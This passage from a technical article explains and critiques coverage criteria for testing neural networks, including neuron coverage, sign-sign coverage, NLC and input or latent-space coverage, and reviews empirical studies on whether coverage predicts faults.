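| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 57.7% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 64.5% |
| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | 37.3% |
| Boundary | 43.3% |
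| Strong activation | 38.5% |
| Top-1 | 61.5% |
| Top-3 | 92.3% |

Part of the variation arises because a test reaches at most one of each neuron's k sections, so full k-multisection coverage takes at least k tests. Ma and colleagues also measured the coverage of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with k = 10,000. Those photographs could cover at most 50% of the sections, and they covered 13.5% on the network VGG-19 and 22.8% on ResNet-50.

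### Pairs of neurons

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a criterion that was harder to satisfy, since a few training images can be enough for full neuron coverage. They adapted MC/DC, which checks that each condition can change a decision by itself. A neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition, and a neuron in the next layer plays the decision. Two tests cover the pair under sign-sign coverage if, between one test and the other,

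1. the neuron in the earlier layer switches on or off,
2. no other neuron in that layer switches, and
3. the neuron in the later layer also switches.

The score is the share of pairs that the tests cover. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches on or off between two tests must be on in one of them.

In the toy network, the sign of f determines the class, so f can serve as the decision. Moving from −1 to 0.8 switches on only the first neuron and changes the class from B to A. Moving from 0.3 to 1.2 switches on only the second and also changes the class from B to A. Moving from 1.2 to 2.2 switches on only the third and changes the class from A to B. The five tests −1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.2 give full sign-sign coverage. The network classifies all five correctly, and all are below 2.5.

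A decision can also change when no neuron in the earlier layer switches. For example, the toy network's answer changes from B to A between 0.3 and 0.8, while only the first neuron is on. Sun and colleagues therefore add three variants in which a large enough change in a neuron's value can replace a switch in the earlier layer, the later layer or both. The developer sets the threshold. If a change of 0.5 in a neuron's total before the ReLU is enough, the pair 0.3 and 0.8 alone achieves full coverage on the variant with a value change in the earlier layer and a switch in the later one.

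Sun and colleagues find tests for small networks by fixing which neurons are on. This makes the network linear, so a standard optimiser can search for a nearby input that flips only the chosen neuron. On ten digit classifiers with a few hundred neurons each, the method gave sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. But the number of neuron pairs grows quickly, and two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons form a million. Yuan and colleagues left the criterion out of their comparison because they found it computationally infeasible for modern networks.

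### Every activation pattern

The most demanding criterion in this family requires a test of every activation pattern. Sun and colleagues call it safety coverage and compare it to covering every path through a program. In the toy network, tests can meet this criterion and still miss a whole interval of one class. The tests −1, 0.8, 1.2 and 3 reach all four patterns but miss the interval of class B between 1.5 and 2.5. The five sign-sign tests also reach all four patterns but miss the interval of class A above 2.5. Both omissions are possible because one test is enough to cover the linear piece above 2, which contains inputs of both classes.

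The criterion also requires too many tests to be practical for a larger network. Fifty-two on-off neurons have 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, possible patterns, and trying that many at a million tests a second would take 143 years. Most of these patterns may never occur, but the tester doesn't know which ones to rule out. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that full safety coverage is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

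A coarser record of the pattern has the same problem. Ma and colleagues recorded only the most active neuron in each layer and counted the distinct combinations. Their 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 combinations on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Almost every photograph was in a part of its own, so the count measured little more than the number of photographs, and passing a test in one of those parts is evidence about only one photograph.

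### Paths and surprise

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) also say that coarse criteria miss some of a network's decision logic, while fine ones need a huge number of inputs that mostly trigger similar logic. They propose counting only the neurons that matter for a decision. To find them, they use layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique that starts from the winning class's score and divides it backwards among the neurons, so that the shares in each layer add up to the score. In each layer they keep the neurons with the largest positive shares, taking enough that those shares together exceed a chosen fraction of the score. These neurons form the input's critical decision path.

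The paths appear to matter to the network's answer. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with the fraction set at 0.9, a path contained on average 17.9% of the neurons in a layer. When Xie and colleagues set the outputs of those neurons to zero, the network's answer changed for every training image. When they zeroed all the other neurons, the answer changed for 0.1% of the images.

To turn paths into a list of parts, they sort the training images of each class into clusters with similar paths and merge each cluster into one abstract path. They then compare a test's path with every abstract path of its predicted class, layer by layer. The measure is overlap, the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either. Overlap runs from 0 to 1, and they divide that range into buckets, 200 in their experiments. Structure-based path coverage is then

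$$\text{SNPC}(T) = \frac{\text{buckets that the tests reach}}{\text{classes} \times \text{clusters per class} \times \text{layers} \times \text{buckets}}.$$

With 200 buckets per layer for each cluster, a twelve-layer network with ten classes and four clusters per class would have 96,000 parts. Many are unreachable. A layer of ten neurons allows at most 32 different overlaps above zero, so at most 32 of its 200 buckets can ever fill. The remaining parts are degrees of resemblance to the training data, which are hard to interpret as kinds of behaviour.

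In the toy network, let a neuron's share be what it adds to f. At x = 1 the first neuron adds 1. At x = 3 the neurons add 3, −4 and 2. In both cases the first neuron alone exceeds the final score of 0.5, so the two inputs have the same critical path. The network is right at x = 1 and wrong at x = 3, but once a tester has tried x = 1, trying x = 3 adds no coverage. A second version of the criterion also compares the values of the neurons on the path with their values for a similar training image. This version could separate the two inputs, because the first neuron outputs 3 at x = 3 and at most 1.5 for class A training inputs.

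Surprise coverage depends only on how far a test's neuron outputs lie from those that the training inputs produced, not on paths. This distance is called the test's surprise, and there are several formulas for it. The tester chooses an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into equal buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test.

This criterion does better on the toy network's failures because it can require inputs beyond the training range. If U = 1 and there are five buckets for the straight-line distance to the nearest training example, the tests 1, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 fall in one bucket each, and four of them expose the fault. But every input in the training range falls in the lowest bucket, so one test there covers them all. Since all five tests receive class A, the tester reaches full coverage without trying class B.

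### A score without a list of parts

Yuan and colleagues object to thresholds and buckets altogether. They argue that neuron outputs are continuous and that neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion that sorts single neurons into a few states misses most of the layer's behavior. They set out eight requirements for a criterion. It should describe continuous outputs precisely and capture the correlation, distribution and density of outputs within a layer. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data, run as matrix operations on modern hardware, and update with little computation as new tests arrive. Preferably, it should also have no settings for the user to choose.

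Their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage or NLC, is based on variance, which measures how widely a neuron's outputs spread, and covariance, which measures how two neurons' outputs vary together. For a network whose layer l has $m_l$ neurons,

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|,$$

where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance.

To compare NLC with earlier criteria, Yuan and colleagues used three test sets. One was the ordinary test set. The other two contained noisy copies of only 100 test images, and one was the same size as the ordinary set while the other was ten times that size. They expected the ordinary set to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, neuron coverage ranked the larger set of copies first. That set added 4.54 percentage points to the coverage from training data, while the ordinary set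 added 2.15. NLC ranked the sets as expected, with increases of 1.03 for the ordinary set, 0.47 for the larger set of copies and 0.05 for the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues concluded that scores on the older criteria depend mostly on the number of tests, and NLC scores on their diversity.

In a critical review published in January 2026, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Under the textbook definition they use, a coverage criterion sets specific requirements for a test set, so that a developer can see which are unmet and when to stop testing. NLC has no list of requirements and no maximum. In the toy network, the tests −1 and 3 give the hidden layer a score of 1, and −1 and 100 give it 2,450. In Yuan and colleagues' own results, the ordinary test set added 0.61 for one network on CIFAR-10 and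 20,327.5 for another on ImageNet, and a developer cannot tell from either number how much remains to be tested.

NLC can also fall when a tester adds tests. Kim and colleagues give the example of two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set contains every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem and update the score only when it rises. The result then depends on the order of the tests. The score rises from 25 to 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, but stays at 100 if they come last, because the procedure discards them.

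Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the same test images 20 times. The lowest NLC score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Drops of this size could easily reverse a close comparison between test sets, but they would not overturn the large differences that Yuan and colleagues reported.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that when the variance stops rising, it is a sign that testing is nearly complete. The toy network shows why this sign is unreliable. The tests −1 and 2.4, both of class B, give the hidden layer a score of 0.49. Adding x = 1, the first test of class A, would lower the score to 0.36, so the procedure would discard that test and the score would appear to have levelled off.

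Two further criticisms concern NLC's formula. The first is that adding up absolute covariances erases the structure that NLC is supposed to capture. Kim and colleagues give two sets of covariances among three neurons that both add up to 16, although the middle neuron varies with both of the others in one set and with neither in the other. They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which would be 56 for one set and 48 for the other. But the determinant is zero whenever any neuron's output stays constant across the tests, as it does for a ReLU neuron that never activates, and they acknowledge that it would not fix NLC's other problems. The second criticism is that the formula sums over layers that differ greatly in scale. The last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the score mainly reflected that layer, although it was meant to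 reflect all of them.

The review also disputes the original experiments, chiefly their assumption that the correct ranking of the test sets was known. Whether noisy copies of 100 images are less diverse than 10,000 separate images depends on how one measures diversity. Kim and colleagues compared the distributions of neuron outputs on a scale where 0 means identical. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed from the full test set by about 0.00006, while copies of 100 similar images differed by 0.011. This is a fair point about neuron activity, but a tester who wants to try many kinds of photograph would still have reason to prefer the 10,000 separate images.

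Another assumed ordering involved the small changes used to make adversarial images. Yuan and colleagues applied them to 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers, and assumed that this set deserved a lower score than the full 10,000 images. Kim and colleagues reply that such images lie nearer to the boundary between classes, where a later version of the network might go wrong. They produced 101 networks with deliberate faults and checked how many each kind of test set exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44 and the perturbed ones 46. The difference is too small to show that perturbed images are better tests, but the result is evidence against treating them as plainly worse.

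Kim and colleagues had no such objection to a separate experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide automatic test generation. A program that looks for unusual inputs can use a rising score without knowing its maximum. To judge whether a test set is adequate, Kim and colleagues recommend building a series of test sets, each containing the one before, so that their order is beyond dispute. They also recommend checking criteria against real or deliberately planted faults.

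## Whether neuron coverage finds faults

In the toy network, tests could reach full coverage on most criteria without exposing a failure. Coverage might be more useful in trained networks. If test sets with higher coverage usually exposed more failures, testers could use it even without a sound theory behind it. Researchers have looked for this relationship since 2017 and found that coverage rises when a test set becomes much more varied, but that it poorly predicts how many failures the set exposes.

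### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Coverage and the number of failures found can rise together for reasons unrelated to the quality of the criterion, the simplest being the size of the test set. On most criteria, adding a test cannot lower coverage, and it never reduces the number of failures found. A set of 1,000 tests will therefore usually have higher coverage and find more failures than a set of 100, so a fair comparison uses sets of equal size.

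Unrealistic inputs also distort the comparison. Adversarial images are made to cause failures, and the changes that create them can push neurons to outputs that ordinary images rarely produce. Much of the early evidence for coverage criteria came from showing that the score rose when such images were added to a test set. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) object in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that this does not show whether the criteria respond to failures on natural inputs. They cite two earlier studies that found no significant link between coverage and failures when all the test inputs were natural.

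The third factor is novelty, since almost any new input moves some neuron to a value it has not had before. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) measured this by adding reworded versions of questions already in the test set. Although the new questions were redundant, average scores on the models' attention layers, which combine information from different words, rose by 3.16% for neuron coverage and by 33.02% for a criterion that counts combinations of the most active neurons. A rise in coverage after adding erroneous inputs therefore means little unless it is compared with the rise from adding the same number of harmless ones.

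### Generating tests to raise coverage

Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, found many disagreements between similar models. It changed images in small steps to increase both the disagreement between a network and its counterparts and the output of a neuron that no test had yet activated. Increasing disagreement directs the tool toward likely failures, so the number of failures does not show what coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues did find that pursuing coverage made the generated images differ more from one another.

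In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately varied coverage. They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that rewards even activity across a layer's neurons, which tends to switch on neurons that would otherwise stay off. Changing the term's weight produced test sets with different coverage. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 images each for eight networks: four digit classifiers, two classifiers of small photographs and two networks that steer a car.

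For every combination of network, attack and activation threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of images the network got wrong. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and they counted 0.7 or above as strong. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and both came from the same digit classifier. Another 33 were negative, and eight combinations had no correlation to report.

Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that raising coverage is likely to harm the detection of failures. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because most of the correlations between coverage and failure detection were weak. The direction also depended on the network, so a tester could not predict it for a new one. At thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, a 56-layer ResNet had correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 under both attacks, while a small digit classifier had a correlation of −0.52 under one of them.

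The attacks' average success rate also fell as the coverage term gained weight, from 65% without the term to 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at a weight of 100,000. Some of this decline probably comes from the method, since adding a second goal leaves an attack less room to achieve the first. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests than against using it to measure existing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they do not consider neuron coverage useless, and that their warning is about using it as the objective.

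Raising coverage had other drawbacks. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and automatic scores of image realism, 1 was strong and favourable, and 44 were unfavourable. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes, 3 were strong and positive, and 21 were negative. Images of some classes activate more neurons, so an attack that tries to raise coverage tends towards those classes.

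### Retraining on the failures

Testers also want failures that help to improve the network. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended a 2020 experiment by Yan and colleagues on this question. Its experiments used images of digits, everyday objects, house numbers and land seen from satellites, and networks with 3,246 to 33.7 million parameters.

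Yang and colleagues used DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool that makes random changes to images, such as rotation, blurring and added noise. They sorted the misclassified images into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained networks on each group. This is a good design because both groups consist entirely of failures, so it separates the value of coverage from the value of training on failures. On eleven measures, most of them involving adversarial images, they found no significant difference between the retrained networks (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). They could have missed a modest benefit from coverage, but would probably have detected a large one.

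Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with two gradient-based attacks, which use the network's weights to calculate which small pixel changes will most increase its error. The attacks produced a significantly higher share of misclassified images than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001), which is unsurprising because DeepHunter makes its changes at random.

DeepHunter still found a kind of failure that a tester using only gradient-based attacks would miss. Networks retrained on images from those attacks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures that the attacks had found. However, coverage may not be the reason DeepHunter found different failures. Every version of DeepHunter in the comparison used coverage, so its random changes to images might have found the same failures without it.

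### Distinct faults in natural images

The experiments described so far used altered images and counted every misclassified one. A network may misclassify fifty similar images for a single reason, and a test set containing all fifty is less useful than one with ten failures that have ten different causes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore used only natural images and tried to count the distinct causes of the failures.

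A network's mistakes can't be traced to a faulty line of code, so they grouped the mistakes instead. They described each misclassified image by 512 features from VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet, together with the correct and predicted classes. A clustering program then sorted the images into groups, and they treated each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained a 12-layer network on 85% of the images in one group. Its accuracy on the remaining 15% rose from zero to about 67% on average, but only to about 28% on the other groups. The groups are therefore a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for faults.

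The team drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of six pairings of a network with an image collection. Within each size, they checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more faults. They tried seven criteria, including neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and two kinds of surprise coverage, which made 210 combinations of pairing, size and criterion. Coverage had a significant positive correlation with faults in 18 of them, compared with the roughly five to ten that chance alone would produce.

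They also tested a measure that ignores the network under test. Put the VGG-16 features of each image in one row of a table V. The geometric diversity of the test set is then

$$G = \det(V V^{\mathsf T}),$$

which is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the rows. Similar images give edges that point in nearly the same direction, so the box is almost flat. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a diversity of only 0.01.

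Geometric diversity correlated with faults in all 30 combinations of network, image collection and test set size. The comparison somewhat favours diversity, since VGG-16 supplied the features for both the diversity score and the fault groups. To check whether these shared features produced the correlation, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered whole test collections, including correctly classified images. Test sets that reached more of those clusters did not contain more faults, which makes a built-in correlation less likely but does not rule it out. In preliminary experiments, neither coverage nor diversity correlated significantly with the number of misclassified images. The advantage of diversity therefore depends on counting the causes of misclassification instead of the misclassified images, and on the method used here to group images by cause.

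### The same tests on deeper networks

More recent work shows how much a coverage score depends on the network. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers with 5 to 54 layers and measured their coverage on standard test images. The figures below are for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75.

| Family | Test images | Layers | Neuron coverage |
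|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | digits | 5, 6, 7 | 23.8%, 59.4%, 67.1% |
| VGG | small photographs | 11, 13, 16, 19 | 48.2%, 46.7%, 45.8%, 41.5% |
| ResNet | small photographs | 21, 37, 54 | 75.4%, 71.8%, 58.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that coverage falls as depth increases. That fits VGG and ResNet at this threshold, but in LeNet coverage nearly triples. At a threshold of 0.3, coverage hardly changes with depth in the two larger families, staying between 87% and 89% in VGG and above 99% in ResNet.

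If a company required 70% coverage at the higher threshold, the same 10,000 photographs would be enough for the first two ResNets but not for the third. The study did not measure failures, so it cannot show whether the deepest ResNet needs more tests.

It does report that sign-sign coverage on the seven-layer LeNet rose from 1.9% with 100 images to 11.9% with 6,400.

### Erroneous and harmless changes to text

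The most direct test of novelty so far used language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Their main results cover BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). They trained the models further for tasks such as sorting news by topic and judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

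They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set, one with small changes that left the model's answers the same and one with similar changes that made them wrong. For instance, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in one question had no effect, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the model's answer. Adding either version to the original texts doubles the size of the test set, so any difference in coverage between the two enlarged sets should come from the errors.

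Erroneous texts added hardly more coverage than harmless ones. The abstract gives the difference as 0.32%, and the body of the paper also gives 0.28%. Averaged over all 33 pairs of results in the paper's table, harmless texts raised coverage by about 4.6 percentage points and erroneous ones by 4.8. On these averages, novelty alone accounts for about 95% of the gain from erroneous texts.

The small remainder is probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that Ren and colleagues tested. It was largest for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 in models like Llama-2, where harmless texts added 1.9 points and erroneous ones added 4.1. But a tester who saw coverage rise by four points could not tell whether the new texts had exposed errors.

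The criteria were much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues adapted Yuan and colleagues' comparison to text, comparing the 5,000 original texts with two sets of near-copies, one of the same size and one larger. A criterion passed if the original texts scored highest and the smaller set of copies scored lowest. Criteria passed in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Boundary coverage on BERT, for example, was 49.6% for the original texts, 42.2% for the larger set of copies and 32.3% for the smaller one. Since the original texts scored higher than a larger set, the score reflected more than the number of tests.

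Most criteria also detected class imbalance. In 30 of 33 cases, 5,000 texts from two classes scored higher than 5,000 from one class, which scored higher than 2,500 from that class. Many of the exceptions in both experiments came from low thresholds, where coverage was already near 100%, or from NLC, which can fall when tests are added.

### Using coverage to guide a search

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps a program find errors. The program started from 1,000 texts and altered them at random by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The coverage-guided versions kept a text for further alteration if it raised coverage. Each version generated 10,000 texts.

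| Guidance | Texts that caused an error | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The paper gives the gain as 4.56% in its abstract and 3.35% in its introduction. The results support the first figure if it means percentage points, because the share of texts that caused an error rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, a relative increase of 29%. This gain applies only to the three criteria together. The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be due to chance.

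The guided search found 29% more errors than the unguided one, but the comparison gave both the same number of texts, not the same computing time. The version with all three criteria took about 265 seconds, and the paper gives no time for the unguided one. At its own success rate, the unguided program would have needed about 2,870 extra texts to find as many errors. If it could generate and check those in the time the guided version spends on coverage, the guidance has no advantage. The count also treats every erroneous text as a separate success, though a program that keeps altering its saved texts could easily find the same fault many times.

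### What remains of the case for coverage

Ren and colleagues defend a limited role for coverage. They consider it a weak signal that points in the right direction, which a search can build on step by step. They also suggest using it to choose a varied sample when people can label only some of the texts. Measuring coverage doesn't require labels, which is an advantage here.

Their diversity results support this only for large differences, such as when a set is padded with near-copies or drawn from a single class. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with geometric diversity on random samples of equal size and found a significant positive correlation in only 13 of 175 combinations. A tester can therefore use coverage to detect a very repetitive test set, but it is unlikely to help them choose between two reasonable ones. The tester could also find near-copies by comparing the inputs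 directly, and check class balance by counting the model's answers.

Coverage is also not especially fast to compute. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that all the measures they timed took seconds for sets of up to 400 images, but geometric diversity was three to five times faster than surprise coverage. On one ResNet, k-multisection and boundary coverage took about 25 times as long as the other measures. For language models, the amount of computation grows with the size of the network. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on translation and summarisation, the search with three criteria took over two hours.

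The case for using coverage to guide a search is stronger, because the gain from combining three criteria is too large to be chance. No one yet knows whether that gain justifies the computing time or carries over to current models, which are far larger than Llama-2.

### Correct and incorrect inputs in the same part

These results are hard to reconcile with the homogeneity premise, under which a network handles either all the inputs in a part correctly or none of them. For neuron coverage, a part is the set of inputs that switch on a given neuron. At a threshold of 0.25, Ren and colleagues' original texts gave BERT a neuron coverage of 100.0%, and BERT classified them all correctly. If the premise held, BERT would correctly classify any text that switches on any of those neurons. Yet small changes to the texts produced thousands that BERT got wrong, and these switched on no new neurons.

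Dividing the space into smaller parts does not solve the problem. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural examples are very sparse in it. Passing a test in one part is therefore weak evidence that the network behaves correctly throughout that part, since it may well contain an adversarial example too. Many other parts contain no natural example to test.

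Among test sets of equal size, Aghababaeyan and colleagues seldom found that those reaching more parts exposed more distinct faults. They should usually have found this if the premise held well enough for natural inputs, as a defender could argue on the grounds that adversarial inputs are rare in practice. The same test sets showed a link between faults and geometric diversity every time, so the faults did vary between test sets in a way that a measure could detect, but the parts defined by neurons did not match them.

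## Coverage counted on inputs, and what random sampling shows

In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments, the diversity measure that ignored the network under test tracked faults better than neuron coverage did. Input coverage also ignores the network. The tester lists kinds of input, such as photographs of wet roads at night, and calculates what share of them the test set includes. Retraining the network doesn't change the score, which is convenient because developers may retrain it hundreds of times. Neuron coverage is less stable. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that one input is enough for nearly 100% neuron coverage if the neurons use the sigmoid function, whose output is always positive. The score is much lower for an equally good network that uses tanh, whose output can be negative.

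Input coverage still needs a list of parts, and a full score supports correctness only if the homogeneity premise holds. Random sampling needs neither the list nor the premise. It gives an upper limit on how often a network fails if the tests resemble the inputs the network will receive in use.

### Combinations of named conditions

Someone testing a driving network might list the conditions that seem likely to matter, such as weather, road type and lighting. Testing each condition separately is not enough, because a network may handle fog alone and motion blur alone but fail when both are present. Combinatorial coverage therefore counts the combinations of conditions that have been tested.

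Ten yes/no conditions, such as "raining" and "dark", have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. Pairwise coverage is a cheaper target. It requires every pair of conditions to appear in all four of its settings: both present, neither present, and each present without the other. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, so there are 45 × 4 = 180 pairwise settings. Each test includes 45 of them at once, one per pair, and six well-chosen tests cover all 180:

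- In test 1, all ten conditions are absent.
- Each condition is present in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two conditions have the same three. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each condition.

Any two of these trios share a test, in which both conditions are present. Because the trios differ, each condition is also present in some test where the other is absent. Both conditions are absent in test 1.

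Pairwise coverage saves tests but can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. Suppose "dark" is present in tests 2, 3 and 4, "raining" in tests 2, 5 and 6, and "oncoming headlights" in tests 3, 5 and 6. Each pair of these conditions occurs together in at least one test, but no test includes all three. Three-way coverage would include that case, but it has 960 settings to cover.

Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, apply the same count to data sets. Their example has four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three features: whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. The four animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of feature values, or 83%. The data set has no hairy animal that lays eggs and no ocean animal that lays eggs. Gaps that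 look impossible can be real kinds of input, and both of these are, since the platypus has hair and lays eggs, and the tuna lives in the ocean and lays eggs.

Some evidence suggests that networks do worse on combinations missing from their training data. Lanus and Freeman describe a model trained on images of aircraft in Southern California that lost accuracy on images from Northern California. Training on the northern images and testing on the southern ones caused no such drop. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairwise settings in the southern images than vice versa. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because two regions can differ in many other ways. But in an experiment with altered images of digits, performance was also higher on test images whose combinations all appeared in the training data.

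The number of combinations grows quickly when conditions can take more than two values. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team then used a single bin each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations. Their 1.97 million recorded states fell into only 6,455 of these (3.36%), an average of about 305 states in each.

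Stefani and colleagues shortened the list further by removing encounters they considered harmless. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, the largest altitude difference that could still lead to a near collision in τ seconds is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}.$$

For encounters with ten seconds left, the team removed differences above 633 feet. It also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the recorded states reached 2,001, or 2.62%. The removed combinations included more than two-thirds of those the recordings had reached.

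The shorter list probably omits some safety-relevant combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart, although the team maintains that it omits none. An aircraft descending away from traffic above it is safe only while it keeps descending. If the network wrongly advised the pilot to climb, the two aircraft could collide, and a tester could complete the shorter list without trying that situation. The list still helps testers find gaps because it specifies each untested combination precisely enough to simulate. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a test in a bin does not show that the network behaves correctly throughout the bin.

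### Spaces learned from training data

Altitude and speed are obvious variables for a collision-avoidance system, but the inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and a list of combinations of pixel values would be enormous and meaningless. Some researchers therefore train an auxiliary network, a variational autoencoder, to describe each image with far fewer numbers. Its encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each of a few dimensions, and its decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn using those means and spreads. The network is trained to rebuild images accurately while keeping the values in each dimension close to a standard bell curve. Nearby points in the resulting latent space usually correspond to similar images, so a tester can divide each dimension into intervals and treat combinations of intervals as the parts to be covered.

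Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, illustrate this with dSprites, a collection of simple black-and-white shapes. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but an autoencoder with six dimensions was enough to describe them. Five dimensions corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth did not vary with the image, so a tester can ignore it. Their method has four steps:

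1. Discard test inputs that are too unlike the training data.
2. Encode the remaining inputs.
3. Divide each useful dimension into intervals.
4. Count the combinations of intervals that the tests reach, taking a chosen number of dimensions at a time.

Combining only a few dimensions at a time keeps the list short, as it does for named conditions. Five dimensions with ten intervals each have 100,000 full combinations but only 1,000 pairwise ones.

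Byun and colleagues count full combinations instead. Their Manifold Combination Coverage divides each of d dimensions into k intervals, placing the boundaries so that every interval of a dimension contains the same number of training images. For a test set T,

$$\text{MCC}(T) = \frac{\text{combinations that } T \text{ reaches}}{k^d}.$$

An example for handwritten digits divides each of two dimensions into ten intervals, which gives 100 parts. Ten dimensions would give ten billion. Some parts may also be unreachable. If two dimensions always rose and fell together and each had two intervals, inputs could reach only two of the four combinations, so coverage could never exceed 50%.

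Dola and colleagues found that test sets with higher coverage contained more inputs that revealed faults, but this link is useful only if it holds between sets of equal size. Their measure was also more sensitive than neuron-based criteria to differences between tests from different generation tools. Byun and colleagues compared criteria on nine models that recognise digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. Their measure was better than the neuron-based ones for building a test set that resembles the expected mix of inputs, but the resulting sets found slightly fewer failures. How well every criterion worked depended heavily on the data, the network and the settings. These results support using learned spaces more strongly for building a balanced test set than for finding failures.

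An autoencoder's categories can also be hard to name. dSprites is an unusually easy case because its images were generated from five independent features. Dola and colleagues note that for ordinary photographs, no method can accurately count or identify the features in a latent space. Byun and colleagues suggest decoding points from an untested part of the latent space into images, so that a tester can at least see what is missing.

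### Inputs that would never occur

An encoder gives every image a position in the latent space, even random static. Without a filter, static could cover a part of the space that contains handwritten sevens, and the score would rise although the tester had learned nothing about sevens. Neuron-based criteria have the same weakness. Dola and colleagues therefore estimate how probable each test input is, given the training data, and discard inputs whose probability falls below a threshold the user chooses.

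They also remove unrealistic parts from the list. In a space with many dimensions, almost all points drawn from a bell curve lie in a thin shell around the centre. With 100 dimensions, nearly all of them are about 10 units away from it. A combination in which all 100 values are close to zero would practically never occur, so a tester should not have to cover it.

The filter can discard too much, because "realistic" here means similar to the training data. If developers collected all their road images in summer, a real photograph of a snowstorm could fall below the threshold. The tester would lose the kind of image that the training data lacked, and the coverage score would not show the loss. Lowering the threshold would keep the snowstorm but might also let in static. A tester should therefore look at the discarded inputs before trusting the score.

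### Categories that the network does not share

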